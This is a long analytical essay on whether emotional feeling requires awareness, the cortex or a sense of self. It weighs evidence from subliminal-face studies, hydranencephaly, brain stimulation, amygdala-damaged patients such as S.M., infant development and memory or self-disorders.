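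LeDoux can explain this easily, since he thinks the body's defences and the feeling of fear come from different processes. But he also thinks bodily arousal is one ingredient of the feeling, so he should expect a calmer body to reduce it at least a little. The result is harder for Prinz to explain, because he thinks fear registers changes in the body. Panksepp's followers could reply that raw fear depends more on the periaqueductal grey than on the amygdala, and that people's ratings partly reflect what they believe about spiders. But the study was small and could have missed a modest fall in reported fear.

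### Learning from what nobody sees

Learning that something unseen is dangerous is different from reacting to an unseen smile. Several early experiments suggested that people could become afraid of a picture without noticing that a shock followed it. In 2020 Gaëtan Mertens and Iris Engelhard reviewed 41 studies of this kind. Most had weaknesses such as poor masking or poor tests of awareness, and the better studies were less likely to report learning without awareness. They also found signs that negative results had gone unpublished, and they found no convincing evidence that fear conditioning occurs without awareness.

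A participant who sees some of the hidden pictures can still fail a test of awareness by bad luck. Suppose she sees one picture in five and guesses the rest on a test with two possible answers per question. She will average 60 per cent correct, but with 16 questions she has roughly a 28 per cent chance of scoring 8 or less, which is no better than guessing. A researcher who keeps only the participants who score that low will therefore keep some who saw a fair number of the pictures.

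Pairing a neutral picture with a pleasant or unpleasant one can change how much people like the neutral picture. This change mostly doesn't occur when researchers flash the pictures very briefly, suppress them from sight or show them away from the centre of vision. Distracting people while they look also tends to prevent it.

Instrumental learning, in which a creature learns which action brings a reward, has a similar history. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people could learn from hidden symbols whether pressing a button was likely to win or lose them money. Lina Skora and colleagues tried to replicate the effect with stricter checks on what people could see, and reported in 2021 that people learned only when they were aware of the symbols.

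These failures don't refute the studies of faces, because a smile already has a meaning for almost everyone, whereas an unfamiliar symbol has to acquire one. Unseen stimuli may be able to trigger reactions people already have but not create new ones. This would limit Zajonc's claim, because many human preferences and fears are learned.

### Processing, unfelt emotion or unnoticed feeling

LeDoux would say that the thirsty students' brains processed the faces and adjusted their behaviour, but no emotion occurred because the students felt none. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls the same event a real but unfelt affective reaction. Followers of Panksepp could say that the students felt something faintly pleasant or unpleasant but failed to notice it, because noticing a feeling takes reflection.

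LeDoux and Berridge agree that the students felt nothing, so they disagree partly about the word "emotion". But a brief inclination to drink is also very different from a lasting emotion state in Adolphs's sense. Berridge accepts that seeing a hidden expression is not the same as having the full emotion. He and Winkielman suggest testing whether hidden expressions of fear, anger, disgust and sadness produce different bodily and behavioural reactions without conscious experience. If hidden fearful faces made people jumpy and cautious for several minutes, while disgusted ones put them off food, "processing" would be a poor description of their state. So far the effects mostly differ only in whether they are positive or negative, and in the price experiment the effect disappeared after a questionnaire.

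An unfelt reaction is hard to tell from an unnoticed feeling. Panksepp's usual test for feeling is whether a creature will work for a state. But Berridge points out that cocaine users will sometimes work for infusions too weak to produce any pleasure or arousal they can report. He explains this by a motivational process he calls "wanting", in quotation marks to show that it need not be conscious. A follower of Panksepp would say that the drug felt slightly good and the users didn't notice.

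One could instead use the hidden faces as the reward. Pressing the left button would flash a hidden smile, and pressing the right would flash a hidden scowl. If people never came to prefer the left button, that would count against an unnoticed feeling, because Panksepp thinks feeling drives this sort of learning. It would also leave little reason to speak of an emotion, so LeDoux's description would fit best.

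If people did come to prefer the left button, researchers could ask them to attend to their feelings just after the face had gone. Winkielman and Berridge say that people cannot access unfelt reactions even when they try to describe their feelings, so if they are right, asking should make no difference. If people who had earlier denied feeling anything could now tell from how they felt which face had just appeared, Panksepp's followers would have the better explanation. That result would not be decisive, because asking would come too late to change people's first reaction to the face but might still make an unconscious reaction conscious. A failure would not be decisive either, because if Block is right that people can have experiences they cannot access, they might have a feeling and never report it.

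## Whether feeling needs the cortex: brain damage and brain stimulation

The students who drank more after hidden smiles all had an intact cortex, so their behaviour can't show whether feeling is possible without one. Brain damage and brain stimulation provide more direct evidence. LeDoux and Brown expect feeling to disappear if the cortical network that makes experiences conscious is missing, whereas Panksepp and Solms expect raw feeling to survive as long as the right circuits below the cortex do.

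### Children born with almost no cortex

Some babies lose most of their cortex before birth, for example through a stroke in the womb. Fluid fills the space, though the brainstem may be intact. Doctors call this condition hydranencephaly and have often classed the children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argues that this classification is a mistake.

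Merker, a neuroscientist, joined an internet group for the parents in 2003 and read more than 26,000 of their messages. The following year he spent a week with five of the families at Disney World and filmed the children, aged ten months to five years. They smiled and laughed, and they cried or arched their backs when something displeased them. When a familiar adult played with a child, the child could go from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise. The neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues had earlier examined four such children at home and judged them all to be conscious.

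Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, followed this up with an online survey of 108 carers, whom they reached through support groups with about 200 member families. These are some of the answers:

| Question about the child | Carers who answered | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 92 | 96% |
| Cries? | 99 | 91% |
| Smiles? | 95 | 89% |
| Shows fear or dislike? | 93 | 67% |
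| Anticipates events, such as a favourite programme? | 90 | 37% |
| Shows awareness of their own body? | 90 | 24% |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt? | 90 | 9% |

Carers may see more in a child than is there. Aleman and Merker reply that carers inclined to exaggerate would have said yes to the last question, since almost any hand movement could have justified it. This is good evidence that they reported honestly what they saw. But whether a child feels pain is a matter of interpretation, and most of the carers who explained their answer mentioned crying. The 96 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence for someone who doubts that the crying expresses a feeling.

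Another doubt is that most of the children have some cortex left, often at the back of the brain and along the midline. Merker thinks this tissue does little, because it is often scarred or cut off from the thalamus. He also points out that visual cortex survives much more often than auditory cortex, yet the children generally hear better than they see. In the survey, 93 per cent of carers said that their child could hear, and only 31 per cent gave an unqualified yes about sight. If the surviving cortex were responsible, we would expect the opposite. The pathways below the cortex explain the pattern better, because the brainstem's hearing system is intact and the optic nerve is often damaged.

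This argument is strong for hearing and sight but weaker for emotion. The surviving midline tissue can extend into the frontal lobe, and Adolphs reports that stimulating part of the midline cortex in people can make them laugh. The best answer to this objection is the case of a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She smiled as other babies do, but when Gamper examined her brain after her death, he found nothing above the thalamus, and the thalamus itself had not worked.

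So a human smile doesn't need a cortex, and it may not need a feeling either. In *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that children with hydranencephaly are awake, respond to things and express preferences. But he thinks it is hard to tell whether they experience anything, because they can't say so. He suggests checking whether their sleep has phases like our dreaming and dreamless sleep. But the brainstem generates much of the dreaming phase, so a child might pass this test without dreaming.

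Sixty per cent of carers said that their child sometimes drifts into a blank, unresponsive state, and most of these carers found it easy to tell when the child was "back". Aleman and Merker also argue that consciousness is the only thing the child could be coming back to. But an observer sees only that the child stops responding and then starts again, which would also happen if the child responded without feeling anything.

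### Rats and cats without a cortex

Surgeons can remove an animal's cortex far more completely than a stroke destroys it. Merker reports that a casual observer would notice nothing wrong with a rat without a cortex in an ordinary cage. It grooms, climbs, swims, plays and defends itself. Females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups, though they are less competent mothers, and cats that lost theirs in infancy can learn to use visual cues to choose the correct arm of a maze.

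LeDoux would expect much of this from survival circuits alone. The more interesting finding is that the rats do as well as intact rats on several learning tests. In 1973 Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély reported that rats without most of their forebrain still learned simple movements to receive electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus. If rewards work because they are felt, as Panksepp thinks, these rats felt something without a cortex. But the cocaine users worked for doses they couldn't feel, so it is risky to infer a feeling from learning alone.

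When the cortex is removed from a young animal, the rest of its brain also develops unusually. Aleman and Merker themselves suggest that the brainstem may be especially able to support consciousness alone if it has never received signals from the cortex. If so, a healthy adult who suddenly lost the cortex might not remain conscious. But consciousness in any brain without a cortex would be a serious problem for LeDoux and Brown, who hold that every kind of conscious experience depends on the cortical network.

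### Stimulating the brain

In *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*, Panksepp cites animals that work to switch subcortical stimulation on or off. Most of these animals have intact brains. Merker adds that stimulating the midbrain and the regions just above it produces the most complete and natural behaviour, while stimulating higher or lower parts of the brain tends to produce fragments of it.

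People can say what such stimulation feels like. Merker cites studies from the 1960s to the 1980s in which stimulating the PAG caused powerful emotional reactions in conscious patients. In an often-quoted case from the 1970s, a patient said during stimulation that somebody was chasing them and they were trying to escape.

Stimulating the amygdala has a different result. In 2018 Cory Inman and colleagues reported on nine people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in the amygdala for medical reasons. Stimulation made them sweat and slowed their hearts, but only one reported fear, which the patient compared to having someone unleash a dog on you. LeDoux can take this as support for his view that the amygdala controls the body's response and does not produce the feeling. The result is also consistent with Panksepp's view that the most basic fear comes from lower in the brain.

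The difference between the two sites is some evidence that the PAG is closer to the source of feeling. But the patients had a cortex, and the PAG sends signals to it through the thalamus and hypothalamus. LeDoux and Brown can say that the cortex received these alarming signals and produced the fear. The patient who felt pursued makes this plausible, because the idea of a pursuer must have come from elsewhere in the brain, not from the electrical current. Panksepp could accept that the cortex supplied this idea and still hold that the terror came first. To test which account is right, someone would have to stimulate the PAG when the cortex could not respond normally, but the patient might then be unable to describe any feeling.

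### Damage to the PAG

If the PAG is the source of feeling, destroying it should remove feeling. Sal-Sarria and colleagues report that large lesions on both sides of the PAG abolished nearly all behavioural signs of consciousness in several mammal species, and that doctors have described a few similar cases in humans. Smaller lesions confined to the PAG leave an animal awake but without emotional expression, which some researchers call an "affective blank stare". Sal-Sarria and colleagues take this as support for their account of what the PAG adds to being awake.

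The lesions fit this account, but they also fit a simpler one, that an animal without a PAG cannot show what it feels because the PAG controls breathing, posture, the voice and the face. A completely paralysed person can still be afraid, so a blank stare does not prove that an animal feels nothing. Adolphs thinks the PAG is part of the emotion state as well as a driver of expression, because it has dense two-way connections with the amygdala and hypothalamus. But an emotion state in his sense need not be felt.

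Large lesions raise a further problem, because the PAG lies among the cells that keep the brain awake. A lesion that spreads to those cells may put the animal into something like a coma, and an animal in a coma feels nothing whichever theory is right. Paul and colleagues warn that in brain recordings, something that merely enables consciousness is easy to mistake for its source, and the same applies to lesions. PAG lesions can show that feeling needs the brainstem, which hardly anyone disputes, but they can't show that the brainstem is enough.

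### Waking a monkey through the thalamus

Newer arguments for a subcortical contribution to consciousness often concern the thalamus. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* (Newen and Montemayor, 2025) relies on an experiment in which Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues stimulated the central lateral thalamus of anaesthetised macaques. The monkeys woke up while the current was on and lost consciousness again when it stopped. While awake, they reacted to pain, sights and sounds, but they were not alert enough for tasks that require focused attention.

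Newen and Montemayor call this state "basic arousal", meaning a sensitivity to pain, pleasure and other basic affective states without focused attention. They think that processes in the upper brainstem and thalamus can produce it without the cortex, as in children with hydranencephaly. They reject the more radical claim, which they attribute to Merker, that consciousness never depends on the cortex. They think that attending to one thing among several and reflecting on oneself both require cortical processing.

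This division is attractive because it means a rat could feel pain without thinking about it, but the macaques are poor evidence for the division. They had a cortex, and the central lateral thalamus has widespread connections to it, so the current may have woken them by activating the cortex. Merker also groups the parts of the thalamus that serve the cortex with the cortex itself, so by his usage the experiment didn't test a brain working without a cortex.

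Recordings from people also suggest that the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex work together in an ordinary brain. In 2025 Zepeng Fang and colleagues reported in *Science* on patients who had electrodes in both structures. When the patients consciously saw a faint image, certain central parts of the thalamus responded earlier and more strongly than the prefrontal cortex, and seemed to drive it. This is evidence against the view that the thalamus is a mere relay, but we can learn little from it about feeling in particular.

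### The woman who wasn't afraid

Patient S.M. lost both amygdalae to a rare genetic disease. Her intelligence, memory and language are normal, but unlike most people, she does not sweat at a warning signal after fear conditioning.

In *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011) tried to frighten S.M. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and spiders, so they took her to a pet shop that sold both. She held a snake for more than three minutes, rubbing its scales and touching its tongue, and never rated her fear above 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous snakes, and the staff had to stop her from touching a tarantula. When the researchers asked why she wanted to touch them, she said she was curious.

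At a haunted house she walked ahead of a group of strangers, laughing while they screamed. She poked one of the actors in the head, which frightened the actor. She rated her fear at 0 throughout but said she was excited, as she is on a rollercoaster. Ten frightening film clips produced little or no fear, although other clips disgusted her, angered her or made her laugh. She remarked that most people would find the frightening clips scary, so she knew what fear was and what usually causes it.

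The researchers also gave her an electronic diary that asked her to rate 50 emotion words at three random times a day. In all 156 entries over three months, she gave the lowest possible rating to "afraid", "scared", "fearful", "nervous", "guilty" and "ashamed". "Fearless" had the highest average. People have threatened her with a knife and a gun, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She remembers being upset and angry about these events, but not afraid.

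Feinstein and colleagues conclude that S.M.'s deficit is largely confined to fear. Her diary fits this conclusion a little awkwardly, because "guilty" and "ashamed" are not words for fear. Perhaps she had nothing to feel guilty about during those three months, and the researchers had no healthy person's diary to compare with hers. They also didn't measure her heart rate or sweating in the pet shop or the haunted house.

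Barrett thinks the usual story about S.M. is too simple. According to *Patient SM*, a page of notes to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, S.M. calls the researchers for support when she is worried or afraid, for example when she did not want to go back to a doctor for painful treatment. Her brain damage also extends beyond the amygdala into nearby cortex, including part of the prefrontal cortex, which makes it harder to say which damaged area explains her behaviour.

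### Panic without an amygdala

Feinstein and colleagues predicted in 2011 that a threat from inside the body could still frighten S.M., because the brainstem would detect it directly. Feinstein, Buzza and Hurlemann (2013) tested this in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* by having S.M. and identical twins with the same disease, B.G. and A.M., breathe air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. At high concentrations, carbon dioxide makes people feel that they are suffocating.

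All three women had panic attacks, compared with three of 12 healthy volunteers, according to the British Psychological Society. The women gasped, looked distressed and tried to get away, and they reported symptoms such as a pounding heart and a fear of dying. Yet they showed no anxiety while waiting for the gas.

Carbon dioxide acts on the lungs, blood vessels and brain, so the experiment didn't show which signals caused the panic. In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues (2016) therefore gave the twins isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that acts mainly outside the brain and makes the heart race. At the highest dose both twins became anxious, and B.G. had a full panic attack, as did four of 15 healthy women. A.M. did not panic, and she was the only participant who reported no breathlessness.

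In a second experiment, the twins noticed changes in their heartbeat or breathing only at doses of 2 micrograms or more, while most healthy women noticed them from 0.5 micrograms. So the amygdala may help people notice what their bodies are doing, as well as respond to external danger. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on two patients, who reacted differently.

### Has S.M. lost the feeling of fear?

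LeDoux and Brown write that damage to the amygdala interferes with the body's responses to threats but not with the conscious experience of fear. Adolphs writes that S.M.'s conscious experience of fear seemed to be lacking, both in experiments and in everyday life. The snakes, the haunted house and the diary are good evidence for Adolphs's view, and the panic attacks are good evidence for LeDoux and Brown's. An earlier questionnaire study also suggested that people with amygdala damage feel as much fear as anyone else, but Feinstein and colleagues object that its patients had incomplete damage, mostly on one side.

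The two descriptions are compatible if the amygdala is a trigger for fear. S.M.'s cortex can recognise a snake and her brainstem can produce a fear response, but without an amygdala, recognising the snake does not easily trigger that response. Suffocation can still frighten her because the brainstem detects it without the amygdala. She has therefore lost most of her fear of external threats but can still feel fear. This supports LeDoux's statement in Nature's *Researchers scare 'fearless' patients* (2013) that there is very little evidence that the amygdala generates conscious fear.

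The rest of S.M.'s case is harder for LeDoux, because she seems to have most of what he thinks fear requires. She has an idea of herself and a concept of fear, and she knew that the large snakes could bite, because the shop assistant kept telling her so. Feinstein and colleagues also describe her as highly aroused in the haunted house. LeDoux can reply that she never really interpreted these situations as dangerous to her, or that she needed the missing signals from the amygdala to do so. Either reply makes the amygdala more than an ingredient whose loss only mutes fear.

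S.M.'s panic doesn't tell us whether feeling arises in the cortex. She was conscious and able to talk throughout, so her cortex was working. Solms would say that her brainstem registered a desperate need for air and that this was the feeling. LeDoux would say that her cortex received signals from her lungs and heart and recognised them as fear. The British Psychological Society asks whether the patients felt fear as the rest of us do, and suggests that S.M. may understand the concept of fear well enough to label it correctly.

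### Roger and the insula

The insula is a region of cortex, folded deep inside each hemisphere, that receives signals from the body. LeDoux and Brown think conscious experience depends on it and other cortical areas, and many researchers have treated the insula as the place where bodily signals become feelings. A brain infection destroyed most of the insula on both sides in a patient known as Roger. It also destroyed his anterior cingulate cortex and much of his medial prefrontal cortex, which lie on the inner surface of the hemispheres.

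Carissa Philippi, David Rudrauf and their colleagues found that his self-awareness was largely intact. In one test, described by Scientific American, he could easily tell whether he or something else was controlling what happened. In 2016 Feinstein and others reported that, although his amygdalae were also damaged, he still said that painful things hurt, and he grimaced, cried out and pulled away, at times more strongly than healthy people do.

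Roger's case rules out the idea that suffering needs an insula. It does not rule out LeDoux and Brown's theory, because much of his cortex survived, including areas on the outer side of the frontal lobes and in the parietal lobes. They never claimed that consciousness depends on a single area. But the more of the network people can lose while still feeling pain, the more LeDoux and Brown need to say which parts, or how much of it, a feeling requires. Otherwise any surviving cortex could be used to explain why a patient still feels something.

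### What would count against each side

Evidence from children without a cortex could weaken the view that feeling needs the cortex, but it is unlikely to refute it. Suppose brain recordings showed that a child's remaining cortex was completely inactive, yet the child learned to press a switch to call for comfort, pressed it only when distressed, and chose a different switch when the first stopped working. It would be hard to believe that the child felt nothing. LeDoux could still say that all of this happened unconsciously, as he does about much of what healthy people do.

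A patient who could report a feeling would provide better evidence. Doctors can temporarily suppress an area of the cortex in someone who is awake. If they suppressed the frontal and parietal areas that LeDoux and Brown's theory relies on, and the patient still reported terror when the PAG was stimulated, that would be strong evidence against the theory. If the terror faded as the suppression increased, while the patient's heart still raced and they could still describe what they saw, that would be strong evidence against Panksepp's theory.

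The clearest test would be someone who had lost the PAG on both sides but could still think and communicate, if only by moving their eyes or by answering questions in a brain scanner. Solms and his colleagues should expect this person to feel neither pain nor dread. On their view, the person would understand the news that they were about to lose their home but would not mind. LeDoux and Brown hold that some human fears involve no survival circuit, so they should expect that the person might no longer be terrified by a snake but could still worry about losing the house.

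## Whether emotion waits for a sense of self: infants, memory loss and altered self-experience

A patient who had lost the PAG but could still talk would be very hard to find, but people who lack some part of the self are much more common. Babies have not yet learned to think about themselves. Brain disease can destroy memories or the meanings of words, and some psychiatric conditions and drugs leave people feeling that they are no longer quite themselves. If emotion needs self-reflection, babies should have no emotions, and adults should lose theirs as self-reflection fails.

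### Lewis and Izard on babies

In *Studying Emotional Development* (2014), the developmental psychologist Michael Lewis divides emotional life into the events that set emotions off, inherited "action patterns" of expression, bodily change and behaviour, and the person's experience of being in such a state. When a nurse pricks a newborn with a needle, the baby cries and her level of the stress hormone cortisol rises. Lewis accepts that her body is in a state of pain. But she can't yet know that the pain is hers, and in his sense of the word she therefore doesn't feel it. He thinks that children become able to do so in the second year, when they acquire the idea of "me":

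| Age | What appears | What Lewis thinks it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | Distress, pleasure, interest | Inherited action patterns |
| By 3 months | Joy, sadness, disgust | Inherited action patterns |
| 2 to 6 months | Anger | Registering that something blocks a goal |
| 7 to 8 months | Fear, for example of strangers | Comparing a face with remembered ones |
| 18 to 24 months | Embarrassment, empathy, envy | The idea of "me" |
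| 2½ to 3 years | Pride, shame, guilt | Judging oneself against a standard |

Lewis gives the example of a driver whose tyre bursts at 60 miles an hour. For 45 seconds he attends only to the steering and the traffic. Once he has stopped, he notices he is shaking, and only then experiences fear. On this view, a baby is always in the position of the driver before the car stops. Lewis also describes a dentist's patient whose gum is numb, so the needle causes damage but no felt pain.

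The dentist's patient is a poor model for a baby because the anaesthetic stops signals from the gum before they reach the brain, and nothing comparable blocks signals from a newborn's skin. The driver is a better model, but he may have been afraid all along and too busy to notice. Anyone who agrees with Block that people can have experiences they don't access will describe him that way.

Lewis's claim is partly a matter of definition, since he uses "feeling", "experience" and "consciousness" to mean thoughts about oneself. He says that newborns do feel pain if "feeling" refers only to the body. But he also compares such states to the body's "knowledge" that it must release insulin after too much sugar, and releasing insulin presumably doesn't feel like anything. If he means this comparison seriously, it implies that a crying newborn feels nothing at all.

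The psychologist Carroll Izard held the opposite view. *Emotion Theory and Research* (2009) describes a feeling as a phase of the brain's activity that the organism senses, not as a thought about that activity. Izard held that such a feeling is always conscious, even if the creature can't name or report it. As children grow, they connect their feelings with memories, words and ideas about themselves, so that a man may come to feel angry whenever anyone criticises his work. But Izard thought the anger itself feels the same as a baby's.

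He points out that babies show interest in human faces and joy at their mother's face long before they show any sign of a self-concept. Babies who undergo circumcision or blood tests without pain relief make the typical expression of pain, which begins to alternate with an expression of anger as they get older. Lewis accepts nearly all of these observations but says that they concern action patterns, so watching more babies' faces won't settle the dispute. Facial expressions are also not entirely reliable signs of emotion. Babies often look surprised when they bring a toy to their lips, because they raise their brows and open their mouths. Lewis reports that most babies look angry when someone holds down their arms, but nearly one in ten looks sad.

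Most researchers who have given an opinion seem to agree with Izard about feeling and with Lewis that the self comes later. Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, questioned people registered for two conferences. Of the 247 who replied, 215 thought newborns have affective experience and 175 thought self-consciousness first develops after birth, so at least 143 (58 per cent) must have given both answers. The survey measures opinion, though, and fewer than a quarter of those registered took part.

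### Embarrassment at the mirror

Lewis has better evidence about embarrassment. In 1989 he and his colleagues published two experiments, the first with 27 children between 9 and 24 months old and the second with 44 children aged 22 months. An adult secretly dabbed rouge on each child's nose and put the child in front of a mirror. Children who touched their own noses counted as recognising themselves. The researchers also had a stranger approach the children to make them wary, and in the second experiment they tried to embarrass them in other ways, such as by praising them lavishly or asking them to dance.

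In both experiments, the children who recognised themselves were more likely to seem embarrassed, which Lewis measures by signs such as smiling, looking away and nervously touching their bodies. They were not more likely to be wary of the stranger. The children in the second experiment were all the same age, so age alone can't explain the link. It could still come from another ability that develops early in some children, such as attention to what other people are looking at.

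The mirror test is an uncertain measure of the idea of "me". In 2011 Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported that only 2 of 82 Kenyan children, aged from 18 months to 6 years, passed it. Many stood still and stared at their reflection. A five-year-old very likely has some idea of herself, so she may fail because mirrors are unfamiliar or because she isn't sure she is allowed to touch the mark.

Lewis and his colleagues later gave easy and difficult tasks to three-year-olds. The children showed more shame when they failed an easy task than a difficult one, and more pride when they succeeded at a difficult one. This makes sense if they were judging themselves by what they ought to be able to do. Happiness doesn't depend on such a judgement. Lewis points out that a lottery winner is happy but has no reason to be proud, because the win had nothing to do with what she did. According to Emotion Researcher's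 *The Development of Guilt as Repair in Childhood*, psychologists now widely accept that emotions like shame and pride require self-reflection.

Lewinski (2016), in *Rethinking the Development of "Nonbasic" Emotions*, summarises a review by Riccardo Draghi-Lorenz and colleagues, who argued that children under two may already be capable of jealousy, shyness and similar emotions. Vasudevi Reddy, one of the reviewers, had described babies of two or three months who smile, turn their heads away and raise an arm when someone greets them, much as a bashful adult might.

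Lewis's general answer to such findings is that similar behaviour can come from different processes. A newborn may copy an adult who sticks out their tongue without using the same abilities as a two-year-old who copies another child's game. That is reasonable, but he then needs to show that a 22-month-old averts her gaze because of a thought about herself. His main evidence is the link with the mirror test, so doubts about the test matter here.

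The case that emotion requires a sense of self is stronger for shame, guilt and pride, because Taylor's argument about shame also supports it. The experiments don't support the same claim about fear, distress or joy. Wariness did not depend on self-recognition. Lewis could say that a wary child who fails the mirror test has the action pattern of fear without the feeling, but the children's behavior at the mirror doesn't show that the feeling was missing.

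### Five kinds of loss

Adults who have lost something can often say how they feel, which babies can't. "Self-reflection" covers several abilities, and these conditions affect different ones:

| Condition | What fails | What mostly survives |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesia after damage to the hippocampus | Lasting memory of new events | The self-schema, words, and the sense that experiences are one's own |
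| Semantic dementia | The meanings of words, and general knowledge | Memory of recent events, and the sense that experiences are one's own |
| Alexithymia | The ability to identify and describe one's feelings | Language, and most other knowledge of oneself |
| Depersonalisation | The sense that one's body, thoughts and feelings are one's own | The self-schema, words and the ability to reflect |
| "Ego dissolution" under psychedelics | For a time, the self-schema and perhaps any sense of being a self | Experience, and some memory of it afterwards |

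### Sadness that outlasts its cause

In *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia* (2010), Justin Feinstein, Melissa Duff and Daniel Tranel showed film clips to five people with severe damage to the hippocampus in both hemispheres. They tested whether the patients' feelings outlasted their memory of the films. The patients frowned and cried at scenes of loss and death and laughed at the funny ones.

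Five to ten minutes after each film, most of the patients with amnesia could recall only a handful of details and some could recall nothing, according to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*. Five healthy people recalled six to eight times as much. Yet the patients' ratings of their own feelings showed that the emotion lasted at least half an hour. One woman cried for several minutes at the sad clips and later couldn't remember a single detail of them, but she was still sad.

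The patients stayed sad longer than the healthy people did. Feinstein suggests that they couldn't come to terms with a feeling they couldn't explain. Another patient said that when she is very sad, she has to "find out why", whereas she just accepts happy feelings. The psychologist Merel Kindt said that the researchers could easily have tested Feinstein's suggestion by telling the patients why they were sad.

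Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues later showed sad and happy films to 17 people with probable Alzheimer's disease. Four of them could recall nothing about the sad films. According to Discover, all four still felt sad after the memory test, and three still felt sad half an hour later.

The judgement theory of emotion has trouble explaining these results. If sadness is the judgement that one has lost something of value, or that the people in the film have, it is hard to say what judgement a woman who had forgotten the film was making. A defender could say that her sadness had become a mood, which needn't be about anything in particular, though it began as sadness about something and seems to have continued without a break.

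The results are weaker evidence against LeDoux and Brown's theory. *Emotional Autobiographical Memories in Amnesic Patients with Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* reports that eight people with damage to the hippocampus described emotional events from their lives much as healthy people did. Such patients still know who they are and what sadness is, so LeDoux and Brown can argue that they noticed the state of their bodies and interpreted it as their own sadness.

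A patient known as Boswell could recall almost no specific event from his life. In 1993 Tranel and Damasio described an experiment in which, over five days, one person was always kind to him, another was neutral and a third was unpleasant. Later he said he didn't know any of them, but when the researchers showed him photographs and asked whom he would go to for help, he usually chose the kind one and almost never the unpleasant one. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy for people with profound amnesia, cites similar evidence that such people can learn the emotional value of experiences. But people can learn from rewards too weak to feel, so although Boswell's choices show that he had acquired a preference, they don't show what he felt.

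Late Alzheimer's disease may not provide the missing case of a person who has feelings but no self-schema. According to *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias*, people in the later stages can still report their daily emotions reliably, even when they can't recall the cause. But they may still have an outdated self-schema. Stanley Klein and colleagues described a woman with Alzheimer's disease who rated her own personality consistently, but as it had been before her illness. By the time people lose even an outdated self-schema, they can rarely tell anyone how they feel.

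A contrary case comes from *Undifferentiation of Somatic Responses to Emotions in a Case of Functional Amnesia* (Tramoni, Khalfa and colleagues, 2008), which studied a patient who had lost much of the past without brain injury and complained of flat emotions. The patient's bodily responses to peaceful and frightening videos did not clearly differ between emotions, unlike those of 13 healthy people who watched the same videos. If losing one's past usually flattened emotion, though, we would expect the same in people like Boswell. Amnesia of this kind often follows severe stress, which could have caused both the memory loss and the flat emotions.

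### Losing the words

Semantic dementia gradually destroys the knowledge behind words, so it seems to offer a test of Barrett's view that emotions depend on learned concepts. For *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014) asked three people with the disease, aged 53 to 70 (Barrett, *Details on the face-sorting study with semantic dementia patients*), to sort photographs of faces by emotion. They separated pleasant, unpleasant and neutral faces, but did not separate angry, frightened, disgusted and sad ones from one another. Giving them six emotion words to guide their sorting did not help, according to *Semantic dementia patients and the face-sorting task*, also in the notes to Barrett's book.

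Similar problems can occur in people with semantic aphasia, who still have the knowledge but have trouble controlling how they use it, usually after a stroke. Souter, Lindquist and Jefferies (2021) found that these patients had difficulty telling negative expressions apart, though they could sort the same kind of photographs by who was in them. Even healthy people become worse at recognising an angry face just after repeating the word "angry" until it seems to lose its meaning.

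This fits Barrett's claim that telling fear from anger takes a concept while telling good from bad does not. The second part of the claim is less secure than the first, because ten people with the same disease also did worse than 33 healthy people at judging whether photographs of scenes were pleasant or unpleasant. *When affect overlaps with concept* leaves open whether recognising valence also depends on semantic knowledge.

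All of these tasks concern faces or scenes, not the patient's own emotions. A man who can't sort a frightened face from an angry one might still be terrified when he gets lost on the way home. To test Barrett's theory, researchers would have to frighten and annoy people with semantic dementia on different occasions and see whether the two states still differed in feeling, bodily response and behavior. Even then, a loss of emotion would be hard to interpret, because the disease often damages the amygdala too.

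People with alexithymia, a trait that is marked in about one person in ten, know what emotion words mean but struggle to apply them to themselves. One of them may say before a funeral that his stomach hurts, but be unable to say whether he is sad, anxious or ill. The psychiatrist Richard Lane and colleagues compared the trait to blindsight, suggesting that these people respond emotionally without being conscious of the feeling. Under Izard's theory, they may instead have the feeling but be unable to put it into words.

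People with high alexithymia scores tend to report more depression and anxiety, so they are unlikely to feel nothing. They seem to know that they feel bad but not in what way. However, the usual questionnaire asks people how well they understand their feelings, and those who understand them poorly may not answer accurately. Alexithymia also comes in degrees, and nobody with it has lost self-reflection altogether, so it is better evidence about what people need to identify an emotion than about what they need to have one.

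### Feelings that seem to belong to nobody

People with depersonalisation disorder feel cut off from themselves, as if watching their own lives from outside, though they know this is only how things seem. Many also say their emotions have gone flat, so a mother may know she loves her child but be unable to feel it. People with the disorder have an intact self-schema, and many constantly reflect on themselves, checking whether the strangeness has gone.

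In 2002 Mauricio Sierra and colleagues showed pictures to 15 people with depersonalization disorder and measured how much they sweated. Their response to unpleasant pictures was weaker and slower than that of healthy people. They responded faster than healthy people to a sudden clap, so their sweat response was not slow in general.

This is the only condition of the five in which emotion itself reliably seems to fade, and it impairs something closer to Sartre's pre-reflective self-awareness than to self-reflection. Perhaps feelings weaken when they don't seem to be one's own. The causation could equally run the other way. If raw feelings give a creature its basic sense of being a subject, as Panksepp and Solms think, then numbing them would make people seem strange to themselves. The numbness is also incomplete, because most people with the disorder find it distressing enough to see a doctor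 about it.

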